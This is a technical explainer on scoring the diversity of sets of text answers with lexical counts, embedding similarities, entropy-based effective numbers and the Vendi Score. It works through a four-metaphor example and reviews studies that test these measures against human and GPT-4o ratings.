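# Measuring the diversity of text answers with embeddings and with counts of distinct wordings

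## How a set of answers becomes a diversity score

A text diversity measure is a formula that takes several pieces of writing and returns a number for how varied they are. Together the pieces form an answer set, which may be one language model's repeated replies to the same prompt, the replies of several models, or a few hundred people's answers to one survey question. Many questions have more than one good answer, so reading a single reply tells you little about the range of answers a model or a group of people would give.

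Researchers usually start measuring diversity because they suspect there is too little of it. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a chatbot on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. Its most probable reply was "I don't know", whether the question was about its name, its age or what it was doing. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, raised a related concern about generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another tries to tell them from real data. The first network can end up producing only a small family of near-identical samples. Each may look fine alone, so scoring the quality of texts one at a time misses the problem.

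A higher diversity score is not always better. Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, note that storytelling calls for high diversity, while factual questions call for low diversity. Nonsense can also score well. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, point out that a model with random, untrained weights could produce a very rich vocabulary of no practical value.

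Estève and colleagues reviewed papers from 2019 to mid-2024 with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title and found 188 that measured diversity numerically. Those papers used roughly 80 measures under more than 100 names, and sometimes one name referred to two different computations. For sets of answers, though, most measures either count distinct wordings, convert the answers to vectors and compare those, or count distinct meanings.

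A tiny answer set is enough to show how far apart the three can land. Suppose the prompt asks for a metaphor about time, and four answers come back:

- Time is a river
- Time is a river
- Time is a flowing stream
- Time is a thief

### Counting wordings

A *lexical measure* uses only the words or characters in the answers, without modeling their meaning. The simplest is the number of distinct strings, which is 3 in this example. Dividing by the number of answers gives 3/4, or 0.75, which makes sets of different sizes a little easier to compare. Answers that differ only by a comma or a capital letter count as distinct unless the researcher removes such differences first.

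Most lexical measures go below the level of the whole answer and count *n-grams*, runs of n consecutive words. Li and colleagues introduced the scores now known as Distinct-1 and Distinct-2:

Distinct-n = (number of different n-grams in the set) / (total number of words in the set)

The four answers contain 17 words, of which 7 are different (time, is, a, river, flowing, stream, thief), so Distinct-1 is 7/17, about 0.41. They contain 6 different two-word runs, so Distinct-2 is 6/17, about 0.35. On Twitter conversations, Li and colleagues' ordinary model scored 0.023 and 0.107 on the two measures, and their best method for reducing stock replies raised those to 0.051 and 0.270. These scores are lower than the four answers' scores because the pool was the model's replies to some two thousand different messages, and common words repeat often in a pool that size. The ratio falls as text accumulates,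 and this length bias makes scores from pools of different sizes hard to compare.

Two different scores are called Distinct-n. Li and colleagues divide the number of distinct n-grams by the number of words, while Guo and colleagues divide it by the total number of n-grams. The four answers have 13 two-word runs in total, so the second score is 6/13, or 0.46, by Guo and colleagues' definition. Guo and colleagues also draw a fixed sample of 40,000 n-grams each time to keep text length from determining the score.

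Another approach asks how much two answers overlap. The *Jaccard overlap* of two sets A and B is the size of what they share divided by the size of everything in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index J of two answers is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" share three words out of five, so J = 0.6. "Time is a river" and "Time is a flowing stream" share three out of six, so J = 0.5. The same formula can compare two whole sets of answers, such as the distinct replies from people and from a model, to measure how far the model covers the human range.

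*Self-BLEU* is a more elaborate overlap score. BLEU began as a way of grading machine translations against human reference translations. For each n from 1 to 4 it takes the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference, with a cap so that repeating a word earns no extra credit. It then takes the geometric mean of those shares and lowers the result if the candidate is shorter than the references. Zhu and colleagues turned this on the answer set itself: treat one text as the candidate and all the others as references, score it, do the same for every text and average. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) writes it as

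Self-BLEU(S) = (1/|S|) Σ BLEU(s, S without s), summed over every text s in S

and a *higher* value means *less* diversity. With n-grams of one and two words only, each "river" answer scores 1, because its twin is among the references. The stream answer scores √(3/5 × 2/4) ≈ 0.55 and the thief answer √(3/4 × 2/3) ≈ 0.71, so Self-BLEU is about 0.81. With the standard four lengths the picture changes a lot. Neither the stream nor the thief answer shares a four-word run with anything else, so without smoothing both drop to zero and the average falls to 0.50. Whoever reports a Self-BLEU has to say which n-grams went in. Estève and colleagues, moreover, describe Self-BLEU as an average over pairs of texts, which can give a different result, since a text may share one phrase with one neighbour and another phrase with a second.

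Both overlap scores rate the "thief" answer as closer to the "river" answer than the "flowing stream" answer is. That is correct for the wording, because "thief" replaces one word with one and "flowing stream" replaces one word with two, but few readers would agree that it is correct for the ideas. Li and colleagues had the same problem in 2015, when they added an existing technique for discouraging repeated wording to their chatbot. The technique increased lexical but not semantic diversity, as in their example of a move from "I don't know" to "I haven't a clue".

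### Comparing vectors

To compare meaning rather than wording, researchers use an *embedding model*, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector or *embedding*. Texts with similar meanings are meant to get vectors that lie close together, but the model has to be trained to do this. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) starts from BERT, a language model that produces one vector for each word or word piece, and tests averaging those vectors into one per sentence without further training. Across seven test collections in which people had rated how alike two sentences were, the similarity of these averages correlated with the ratings at only 0.55, compared with 0.61 for averages of much older word vectors.

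The fix was to train on pairs of sentences. Two copies of the network with identical weights each read one sentence and average its word vectors into a sentence vector, giving *u* and *v*. The training data were about a million sentence pairs with human labels for whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or neither. A small classifier receives *u*, *v* and the absolute difference |*u* − *v*| and predicts the label. Training adjusts the shared weights to reduce the classifier's errors, so the network learns sentence vectors that make these relations easy to predict. Cosine similarity is used only after this training, and its average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.75.

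Reimers and Gurevych describe two more direct recipes. If people have already scored pairs for similarity, the network can learn to make the cosine of *u* and *v* match the human score. Or each training example can be a triplet: an anchor sentence *a*, a sentence *p* that belongs with it and a sentence *n* that does not. The quantity to minimise is then

max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + ε, 0)

where ‖a − p‖ is the distance between the vectors of *a* and *p*, and ε is a margin. The penalty is zero once *n* lies at least ε farther from the anchor than *p* does. Until then, training pulls *p* in and pushes *n* away. If the pairs that belong together are paraphrases, paraphrases end up as neighbours.

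Sentences end up as neighbours, however, only if the training pairs treat sentences like them as similar. In one of the paper's experiments, the triplets came from Wikipedia, and two sentences counted as similar if they sat in the same section of an article. In one triplet, the anchor was about the broadcaster Alice Arnold joining the BBC's radio drama company in 1988, and its partner was about her gaining media attention in 2012. The sentence to push away said that she was a keen amateur golfer. The first two aren't paraphrases, yet a network trained this way places them together. A learned notion of similarity can also work less well on new topics. On a collection of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, the correlation with human ratings was 0.74 when all three topics appeared in training and 0.51 when the test topic did not.

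The main advantage of vectors is speed. Reimers and Gurevych estimated that BERT takes about 65 hours to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences if it must process the two sentences in each of the roughly 50 million pairs together. Computing one vector per sentence takes about five seconds, and comparing the vectors takes a hundredth of a second.

The usual comparison is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

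cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides out their lengths, so only direction counts. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. What a value in between signifies depends on the model that made the vectors. For the example, then, here are some invented cosines next to the real word overlaps:

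| Pair | Cosine (invented) | Jaccard overlap of words |
|---|---|---|
| river and river | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| river and stream | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| river and thief | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| stream and thief | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The cosines rank the stream nearer to the river, as a reader would. To get one number for the set, take the *mean pairwise similarity*, the average over all pairs. With n answers and sᵢⱼ for the similarity of answers i and j,

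mean pairwise similarity = (2 / (n(n − 1))) Σ sᵢⱼ, summed over the pairs with i < j

The river answer occurs twice, so there are four answers and six pairs, with a mean similarity of (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 6 = 4.9 / 6 ≈ 0.82. One minus this is the *mean pairwise distance*, 0.18. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) collected 21 ways of scoring diversity from embeddings and name this as the most commonly used. Guo and colleagues halve each distance so that the result must lie between 0 and 1, which would turn 0.18 into 0.09. Deleting the duplicate river answer before averaging lowers the mean similarity to 0.77, which raises the diversity score to 0.23 even though only a repeat was removed.

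*Rao's quadratic entropy* handles repeats by weighting. List the different kinds of answer, write pᵢ for the share of the set that kind i makes up and dᵢⱼ for the distance between kinds i and j, and compute

Q = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ, summed over the pairs with i < j

The shares are 1/2 for the river, 1/4 for the stream and 1/4 for the thief. With distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, the sum is 0.0125 + 0.0375 + 0.01875 ≈ 0.069. This counts each pair once, as *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) does. Counting each pair in both orders doubles the result to about 0.14, which is the average distance between two answers drawn at random from the set when the same answer can be drawn twice. A repeat happens a quarter of the time and has distance zero, so the doubled sum is exactly three quarters of the mean pairwise distance.

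### Counting meanings

The remaining option is to sort the answers into *meaning classes*, groups whose members say the same thing even if they word it differently, and count the groups. A person, a language model that judges pairs of answers, or a clustering program that runs on embeddings can do the sorting. In the example, most judges would put the river and the stream together (time flows) and leave the thief alone (time takes things from us), which makes 2 meaning classes. A stricter judge might separate the river from the stream because one is large and the other small, and would report 3.

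A bare count ignores how common each class is. If 99 people in a hundred say that time flows and one says that it steals, the count is still 2. The usual correction borrows *Shannon entropy* from information theory. With pᵢ for the share of class i,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

This is 0 when every answer falls into one class and reaches its maximum, ln n, when n classes are equally common. Entropy comes in awkward units, so ecologists take its exponential:

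D = exp(H) = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The result is an *effective number*, the number of equally common kinds that would be as diverse as the set. Ecologists have used effective numbers to describe how many species a habitat holds. Van Dam explains that they are convenient because pooling two collections with no kinds in common and the same pattern of shares doubles the effective number. Entropy does not double in this way. Going from four equally common kinds to eight raises the effective number D from 4 to 8, but raises the entropy H only from 1.39 to 2.08.

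The formula works with any way of sorting answers into kinds. If the kinds are distinct strings, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, H is 1.04 and the effective number is about 2.83, slightly below the plain count of 3 because the river takes up half the set. If the kinds are meaning classes, the shares are 3/4 and 1/4, H is 0.56 and the effective number is about 1.75. The scores differ only because the meaning classes merge the river with the stream.

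### The Vendi Score

Sorting forces a yes or a no on every pair, and the river and the stream are neither quite the same nor quite different. Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, wanted an effective number that accepts degrees of similarity. They begin with a table K that has one row and one column per answer, and the similarity of answers i and j in cell (i, j). For the four answers, with the invented cosines, it is:

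| | river | river | stream | thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **river** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| **river** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| **stream** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| **thief** | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Divide every cell by the number of answers, 4, and compute the *eigenvalues* of the resulting matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector that it leaves pointing along the same line. An n × n table of this sort has n of them, and here they work like shares: each gives the weight of one independent direction in which the answers vary. Two conditions make this possible. Each answer must have similarity 1 with itself, which makes the eigenvalues add up to 1, and the table must be positive semidefinite, a technical condition that cosine tables always meet and that rules out negative eigenvalues. The score is then the exponential of the Shannon entropy once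 more, with the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ in place of the class shares:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where 0 ln 0 counts as 0

For the table above, the eigenvalues are about 0.866, 0.101, 0.033 and 0. The last is zero because the duplicate river adds no new direction. The other three eigenvalues contribute 0.125, 0.232 and 0.112 to the entropy, for a total of 0.469, and exp(0.469) ≈ 1.60. By this measure, the four answers are about as varied as 1.6 completely dissimilar ones.

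Friedman and Dieng prove that the score runs from 1, when all answers are alike, to n, when every pair has similarity 0. For a given set of answers, the score depends on the similarity function, which the user supplies. If similarity is 1 for strings that match exactly and 0 otherwise, the Vendi Score of the example is 2.83, the effective number of strings. If it is 1 for answers in the same meaning class and 0 otherwise, the score is 1.75. The Jaccard overlap of words gives about 2.19. The earlier effective numbers are thus special cases of the Vendi Score, and the 1.60 comes from the invented cosines.

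The gap between 1.75 and 1.60 can be split in the same way. Starting from the all-or-nothing similarities behind 1.75, raising the thief's similarity to the other three answers from 0 to 0.7 lowers the score to 1.41, because the thief now adds little diversity. Lowering the similarity of river and stream from 1 to 0.9 then raises the score to 1.60. The meaning classes leave out both what the thief has in common with the other answers and the small difference between river and stream. Real cosines would change both steps. They often stay well above zero for unrelated texts, which alone can keep a Vendi Score close to 1.

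Friedman and Dieng mainly criticize average similarity for how it behaves as variety grows. If sets of answers contain 2, 4 and 8 equally frequent kinds that are completely dissimilar, the average distance between two answers drawn at random is 0.50, 0.75 and 0.875, and it approaches 1 as more kinds are added. The Vendi Score for the same sets is 2, 4 and 8, which makes it much easier to see whether a change to a prompt doubled the number of ideas.

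### Variety, balance and disparity

All of these formulas have counterparts in other sciences, and one of those counterparts provides the best vocabulary for explaining why the formulas disagree. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, compared how ecologists, economists and energy planners use the word "diversity" and found that the same three properties underlie their uses. *Variety* is how many kinds of thing there are. *Balance* is how evenly the things are spread over the kinds. *Disparity* is how different the kinds are from one another. Diversity increases when any one of these increases and the others stay fixed.

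Any one of the three can mislead by itself. Twenty kinds of beetle make a less diverse community than a somewhat smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals, although the beetles win on variety. An electricity supply that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than an even mix of three more similar ones, although it wins on disparity. Here are the scores for the four answers, with the property that each one tracks:

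| Measure | Score | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct strings | 3 | variety of wordings |
| Meaning classes | 2 | variety of ideas |
| Effective number of strings | 2.83 | variety and balance of wordings |
| Effective number of meanings | 1.75 | variety and balance of ideas |
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.82 (higher is less diverse) | disparity, and repeats |
| Rao's quadratic entropy, each pair once | 0.069 | all three |
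| Vendi Score | 1.60 | all three |

Estève and colleagues class average pairwise distance as a pure disparity measure, which holds if each answer counts as its own kind. Su and colleagues list that as one legitimate way to assign texts to kinds, along with using labels or clusters. If the two rivers count as one kind, however, a repeat changes the balance between kinds and raises the average similarity, so the measure also depends on balance. Distinct-n has no row because Estève and colleagues leave it out of their scheme, since it can fall when a new wording arrives with enough old words.

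Stirling also offered a single formula with two dials, α and β, that isolates each property in turn:

Δ = Σ (dᵢⱼ)^α (pᵢ pⱼ)^β, summed over the pairs with i < j

For the three strings in the example, setting both α and β to 0 counts the pairs of kinds, which gives 3 and reflects variety. Setting α = 0 and β = 1 gives 0.31, which depends on the shares. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 adds up the distances and gives 0.7, the disparity. Setting both to 1 gives Rao's quadratic entropy, 0.069. Estève and colleagues don't use this combined formula because later work found flaws in it, but they keep the three properties.

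Stirling's more useful warning for answer sets is that variety and balance depend on a prior judgement about disparity. Before counting kinds, one must decide how different two things have to be to count as separate kinds. The string count gave two kinds for the river and the stream, while the meaning count gave one, and no formula settled which was right.

Pairwise similarities also don't determine how many distinct ideas a set of answers contains. Van Dam gives an example of three industries with three occupations each. In one version, all three industries share the same single occupation. In the other, each pair of industries shares a different one. Every pair has a Jaccard overlap of 1/5 in both versions, so Rao's quadratic entropy is 4/15 in both, although the first version has seven occupations in total and the second has six. Van Dam's alternative pools the occupations, computes their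 effective number and divides by the average effective number within one industry, which gives 2.08 for the first version and 1.89 for the second. The same problem arises if the industries are answers and the occupations are the ideas they mention. If the Jaccard overlaps are their only input, mean pairwise similarity and the Vendi Score are the same for the set with seven ideas as for the set with six.

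## Word counts and embeddings tested against human ratings

Researchers can't tell from the formulas alone which measures agree with readers. To find out, they need answer sets whose diversity they know in advance, or people to rate a few hundred sets, and preferably both. Tevet and Berant (2020) ran the first systematic test of this kind in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*. The language models in it are long out of date, but researchers were still testing new measures on its data in 2026.

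### Building sets of known diversity

Tevet and Berant produce answer sets at different settings of something that controls diversity, then check whether a measure sorts the sets in the order of the settings. They express the agreement as Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The three tasks are writing the last sentence of a five-sentence story, replying to a Reddit comment, and continuing three words from a film script.

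One half of the test varies *temperature*, a setting that applies when a language model picks its next word at random. Raising it gives less likely words more of a chance. Tevet and Berant generated sets of ten answers at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. For a story in which a man smells burning, sees a fire next door and calls the authorities, most of the ten endings at temperature 0.25 were "It was a fire." At 1.1 the endings varied much more, but some made no sense, such as "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was."

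In the other half, crowdsourcing workers wrote the answers. Each worker gave five answers to a prompt, as different in content and structure as possible, then chose one and reworded it five times, keeping the content. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one varied set includes "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while a set with little variety in content has "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and three more answers with the same meaning. Each task had 200 such sets, half of each kind, and Tevet and Berant later collected about 6,000 in all as a public benchmark called McDiv.

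### What people can rate

Other workers rated the sets from 1 to 5 for diversity, with ten ratings per set. In pilot sessions with graduate students, Tevet and Berant found that people gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of bad answers. They therefore had each worker rate the quality of one answer before rating the diversity of the set, with an instruction to ignore quality in the second rating. If raters cannot keep quality and variety apart, the scores from any measure that does not depend on quality will differ from their ratings, even when it measures variety correctly.

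Tevet and Berant tested human ratings made pair by pair, the way mean pairwise similarity works. Workers rated the similarity of every pair in a set of dialogue replies, and the average of these ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with temperature, compared with 0.81 for a single rating of the whole set. The pair ratings also cost three times as much to collect. The comparison is not quite fair, because the pair ratings covered sets of five replies and the whole-set ratings covered sets of ten.

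### The scores

The table gives the rank correlations for stories, dialogue and three-word prompts, in that order. Distinct-n here is the share of n-grams that are distinct, averaged over n from one to five. The n-gram cosine compares vectors of n-gram counts and uses no embedding model. The Sentence-BERT score is the mean pairwise cosine between embeddings, with its sign reversed. The last column covers a subset in which the two kinds of set have equally varied wording.

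| | Temperature sets | Written sets | Written sets, wording matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76, 0.89, 0.91 | 0.57, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.04, −0.01, 0.12 |
| N-gram cosine | 0.71, 0.89, 0.87 | 0.56, 0.33, 0.36 | 0.05, 0.04, 0.28 |
| Sentence-BERT cosine | 0.65, 0.80, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.59, 0.68 | 0.68, 0.60, 0.75 |
| Human rating of the set | 0.69, 0.81, 0.79 | 0.85, 0.63, 0.78 | 0.78, 0.70, 0.84 |

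On the temperature sets, counting n-grams tracks temperature more closely than either the embeddings or the human ratings do. This doesn't make Distinct-n a better measure of diversity than human ratings, because temperature is a generation setting, not a judgment of how diverse the answers are. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes the form of the text rather than its content. The quality bias may also have made the human ratings track temperature less closely, because the highest temperatures produce the most garbled answers.

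The order reverses on the written sets, where Sentence-BERT does better than Distinct-n. With the best possible cutoff between "varied" and "not varied", Sentence-BERT sorts 90% of the story sets correctly, compared with 77% for Distinct-n and 95% for the human ratings. For dialogue the figures are 79%, 67% and 81%, so the embeddings are nearly as accurate as the human ratings there.

If the workers had varied their wording equally in both kinds of set, as they were supposed to, Distinct-n could not have told the two kinds apart. Its correlations of 0.33 to 0.57 mean that five rewordings of one answer tended to share more words than five different answers did. To remove this clue, Tevet and Berant sorted all the written sets by Distinct-n, cut the list into groups of 40, and drew equal numbers of varied and unvaried sets from each group. This makes Distinct-n's correlation about zero by construction,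 so its zeros in the last column are not a finding. Sentence-BERT's correlations fell from 0.75, 0.68 and 0.80 on the full benchmark to 0.63, 0.53 and 0.73 on the matched half. Some of what embeddings get right on ordinary sets therefore probably comes from wording, but most of their correlation remains after the matching.

### The same data in 2026

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, tested the written sets with a measure that needs no embedding model. A language model reads the answers in sequence, and the measure multiplies how hard the last answer is to predict from the others by a term for how plausible each answer is on its own. With the best cutoff, it sorted 84.6% of the three-word prompt sets correctly, compared with 89.7% for Sentence-BERT, an embedding model from 2019. It trailed by up to 21% elsewhere, and using a larger language model did not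 close the gap. They also chose their formula after seeing its results on the whole benchmark, which if anything would inflate its scores.

Khoriaty and colleagues also found a flaw in how the unvaried sets were made. Those sets consist of rewordings of specific, dramatic endings, which are harder for a language model to predict than the typical ending in a varied set. A measure based on predictability may therefore score the unvaried sets too high. It is less clear whether the flaw affects cosine similarity.

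*PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) reused the human ratings of the temperature sets to test its measure with five embedding models, including two recent ones from the Qwen3 family. The measure joins the vectors of a set into the shortest possible network of links, adds up the squared lengths of the links and divides by four. It followed the ratings well for dialogue and prompts but not for stories. The mismatch came from exact duplicates, which appeared in 58.1% of the story sets, where the ratings depended strongly on how many different endings a set had. A duplicate adds a link of length zero, so the measure ignored repeats that the raters had marked down. Agreement improved after Ba and colleagues deleted the duplicates. When a model keeps returning the same sentence, a count of distinct strings may come as close to readers' ratings as any embedding-based measure.

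Embedding scores can also disagree with human ratings when texts share an opening. *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025) checked DCScore, a diversity score computed from embeddings, against three people's rankings of datasets generated at different temperatures. Agreement was lower in the two settings, out of four, where more of the texts began with identical content. The raters tended to ignore the identical part and judge what came after it. DCScore used embeddings of the whole text, including the opening, so it came out lower than the variety of the rest would justify. Language models often start their replies to a prompt in the same way, so this problem is not rare.

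### Contradictions and clusters in dialogue

Two measures from 2022 were designed to capture meaning more closely than an average cosine does. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, used a model that labels a pair of sentences as a contradiction, an entailment (one follows from the other) or neutral, the same three labels that Reimers and Gurevych had used to train Sentence-BERT. The model labels every pair of answers in both directions. Each contradiction adds 1 to the score, each entailment subtracts 1, and neutral pairs add nothing. Three answers make six ordered pairs, so two contradictions, one entailment and three neutral pairs give a score of 2 − 1 = 1. In a refined version, the model's confidence in its label replaces the 1.

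The refined version had a correlation of 0.62 with the intended diversity on Tevet and Berant's written dialogue sets, compared with 0.59 for Sentence-BERT and 0.63 for the human ratings. With 200 sets, the confidence intervals of all three overlap, so the data are not enough to rank them.

In their side experiments, counting neutral pairs as diverse, on a par with contradictions, lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.59 to 0.24. The number of entailments alone had a correlation of −0.65, as strong as the refined score's 0.64, while the number of contradictions reached only 0.46. Most of the useful signal seems to come from detecting answers that mean the same thing, and other researchers have since trained classifiers to do this.

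Han, Kim and Chang (2022), in *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation*, measured something slightly different: the variety of a chatbot's replies across many prompts, with one reply to each. They point out that a chatbot can give several contradictory replies to one prompt and then the same several replies to the next, and a score computed prompt by prompt will miss this. Their measure, Sem-Ent, starts from a collection of real dialogues:

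1. A language model turns every reply in the collection into a vector, and a clustering program sorts the vectors into 20 groups.
2. Each reply from the chatbot under test goes to the nearest group.
3. The score is the Shannon entropy of the shares of the groups, which here can reach at most ln 20, about 3.0.

The groups correspond roughly to kinds of reply. In the real dialogues, the five largest groups held almost half of all replies and contained many remarks like "Thank you" and "Not yet". The small groups held replies about phones, cars and computer viruses.

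To test Sem-Ent, Han and colleagues combined two chatbots with four ways of choosing words, which gave eight systems and 28 pairs. For each pair, they collected 25 judgments of which system's replies were more diverse, then converted the judgments into one score per system. Sem-Ent had a correlation of 0.81 with those scores, compared with 0.35 for Distinct-3.

Each correlation rests on only eight points, so the difference between them is uncertain. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval around 0.81 runs from about 0.25 to 0.96, and the one around 0.35 from about −0.47 to 0.85. The same experiment included the entropy of three-word runs, which takes account of how often each run occurs and uses no embeddings. Its correlation was 0.70, so much of the gap between Distinct-3 and Sem-Ent may come from using entropy rather than from using meaning.

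### A language model as the rater

Human ratings are slow to collect, and *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o for most of the rating. In the main task, a model receives a few concepts, such as walk, dog, take, park and couple, and writes sensible sentences that contain all of them. The rater then compares two sets of four sentences and picks the more diverse one.

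When asked directly which of two sets was more diverse, GPT-4o chose the second in 87% of pairs, even though the order was random. Zhang and colleagues therefore had it score each set separately from 1 to 5, five times, and compared the averages. The prompt included eight examples rated by people with linguistic training. As a check, five other people judged 70 pairs, and GPT-4o's choice matched theirs 80.6% of the time on average. The five people agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of 0.45 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect), so GPT-4o could hardly have matched them much more often.

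Three models wrote the sentences, and Zhang and colleagues counted how often each of 12 measures picked the same set as GPT-4o. Random guessing would match GPT-4o 50% of the time.

| Measure | GPT-4-turbo | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, up to three words | 48.4% | 50.7% | 52.7% |
| Distinct-4 | 64.0% | 69.0% | 61.7% |
| Mean pairwise cosine | 76.9% | 80.0% | 71.9% |
| Vendi Score on embeddings | 79.3% | 81.1% | 73.1% |

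The embedding scores lie within a few points of each other, so in this test the choice among them mattered much less than using embeddings at all. Su and colleagues compare 21 embedding scores.

Nearly all of the advantage of embeddings over word overlap came from deliberately bad text. Half of the methods for making sets produced sensible sentences, some of them paraphrases of one another. The other half produced fluent nonsense, sentences with their nouns swapped around, and sentences with all their words in random order. For the GPT-4-turbo sets, Self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o on 73.5% of the sensible pairs, slightly more than mean cosine at 72.3%. On the bad pairs, Self-BLEU agreed on 27.6% and mean cosine on 80.7%. For the other two models, mean cosine led by 3 and 8 points on sensible text and by 52 and 30 points on bad text.

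The average scores show why. Zhang and colleagues subtract Self-BLEU from 1, so a higher score means more diversity. Ordinary sets score 0.80, fluent nonsense 0.81 and randomly ordered words 0.97, because shuffling breaks up almost every run of words that the sentences had in common. Word order hardly affects the mean cosine distance, which is 0.27 for ordinary sets and 0.28 for shuffled ones. Fluent nonsense has a mean cosine distance of 0.42. GPT-4o was told not to treat nonsense as diversity, but it presumably still rated fluent nonsense as more diverse than shuffled words, which matches the order of the cosine scores but not the Self-BLEU scores.

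The 70 pairs that people checked were all of high quality, so the result for the bad text depends on GPT-4o's judgments alone. The embeddings also scored nonsense as more diverse than sensible sentences, at 0.42 against 0.27. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody should score diversity without also looking at quality.

The comparison was repeated on two other tasks, using sets from earlier work. Self-BLEU and mean cosine did about equally well on explanations of why an absurd statement is absurd, at 77.3% and 76.4%. On varied sentences relating two concepts, Self-BLEU got 59.7% and mean cosine got 66.6%. So for competent text, which is what most current models write, embeddings seem to have a small advantage over word overlap, and it depends on the task.

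### How word counts go wrong by themselves

Distinct-n has a length bias that is unrelated to meaning. The four metaphors from before had a Distinct-1 of 7/17, or 0.41. Adding a fifth answer, "Time is a healer", gives the set a new idea and a new word, but the answer also repeats three old ones, so Distinct-1 falls to 8/21, or 0.38. Distinct-2 falls too, from 6/17 to 7/21.

Longer texts have the same effect as more texts. Imagine a speaker who knows ten words and picks each next word at random, all ten being equally likely. The chance that a given word has not come up after C picks is (9/10)^C, so the expected number of different words is 10 × (1 − 0.9^C):

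| Words spoken | Expected different words | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.10 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 8.78 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 9.85 | 0.25 |

The score drops by more than two thirds even though the speaker has not changed. Every extra word adds one to the total, but adds to the number of distinct words only if it is new. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* that psychologists studying children's speech had run into this problem by the 1940s. Giving shorter replies will therefore make a chatbot look more diverse, whether or not anyone intends it.

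Liu and colleagues' correction replaces the total number of words with the number of different words that random picking would produce:

EAD = N / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C))

EAD stands for expectation-adjusted distinct. N is the number of different words in the set, C is the total number of words, and V is the size of the vocabulary. With V = 10, the speaker above scores about 1 at every length. For real text, Liu and colleagues recommend a fixed V, such as 30,522, the size of BERT's vocabulary.

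The correction was tested on ten dialogue systems and two collections of conversations, with crowdsourcing workers rating sets of 15 replies. On everyday conversations, the rank correlation with the ratings rose from 0.42 for the original score to 0.62 for the corrected one. On film subtitles, it rose only from 0.62 to 0.65. Two of the systems had the same Distinct score, 2.35, but one gave longer replies (9.9 words on average against 8.7). As intended, the corrected score ranked that system higher, 5.23 to 4.80, and so did the raters, 5.35 to 5.08.

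The raters' instructions asked them to judge only lexical diversity and told them not to count distinct words, because new words are harder to add as a sentence gets longer. EAD's correction rests on the same premise, so some of its agreement with the ratings came from the instructions. The result also doesn't show whether EAD tracks variety in content.

The formula assumes that all words are equally common, but in real text a few words make up a large share of the total and start repeating almost at once. With V = 30,522, the correction does practically nothing for a small set. The 17 words of the metaphors give an expected count of 16.996, and even 1,000 words give about 984. Comparing ten short answers with twenty therefore still requires samples of equal size. The correction becomes large only at tens of thousands of words, with 30,000 giving about 19,100. Liu and colleagues found that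 the corrected score still falls with length on Twitter posts, and they suspect that the length limit there makes people pack more into short texts.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib et al., 2024) computed nine diversity scores, most of them lexical, on summaries that six language models wrote of 500 news articles from each of two collections. One score was the compression ratio, which is the size of the combined text divided by its size after file compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio means low diversity. The ratio had moderate to high correlations with almost all the n-gram scores, and it runs much faster than comparing every pair of texts. The exception was Self-BLEU, which barely correlated with the ratio. However, almost all Self-BLEU values were between 0 and 0.05, since summaries of different news stories share few long phrases, and such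 a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect.

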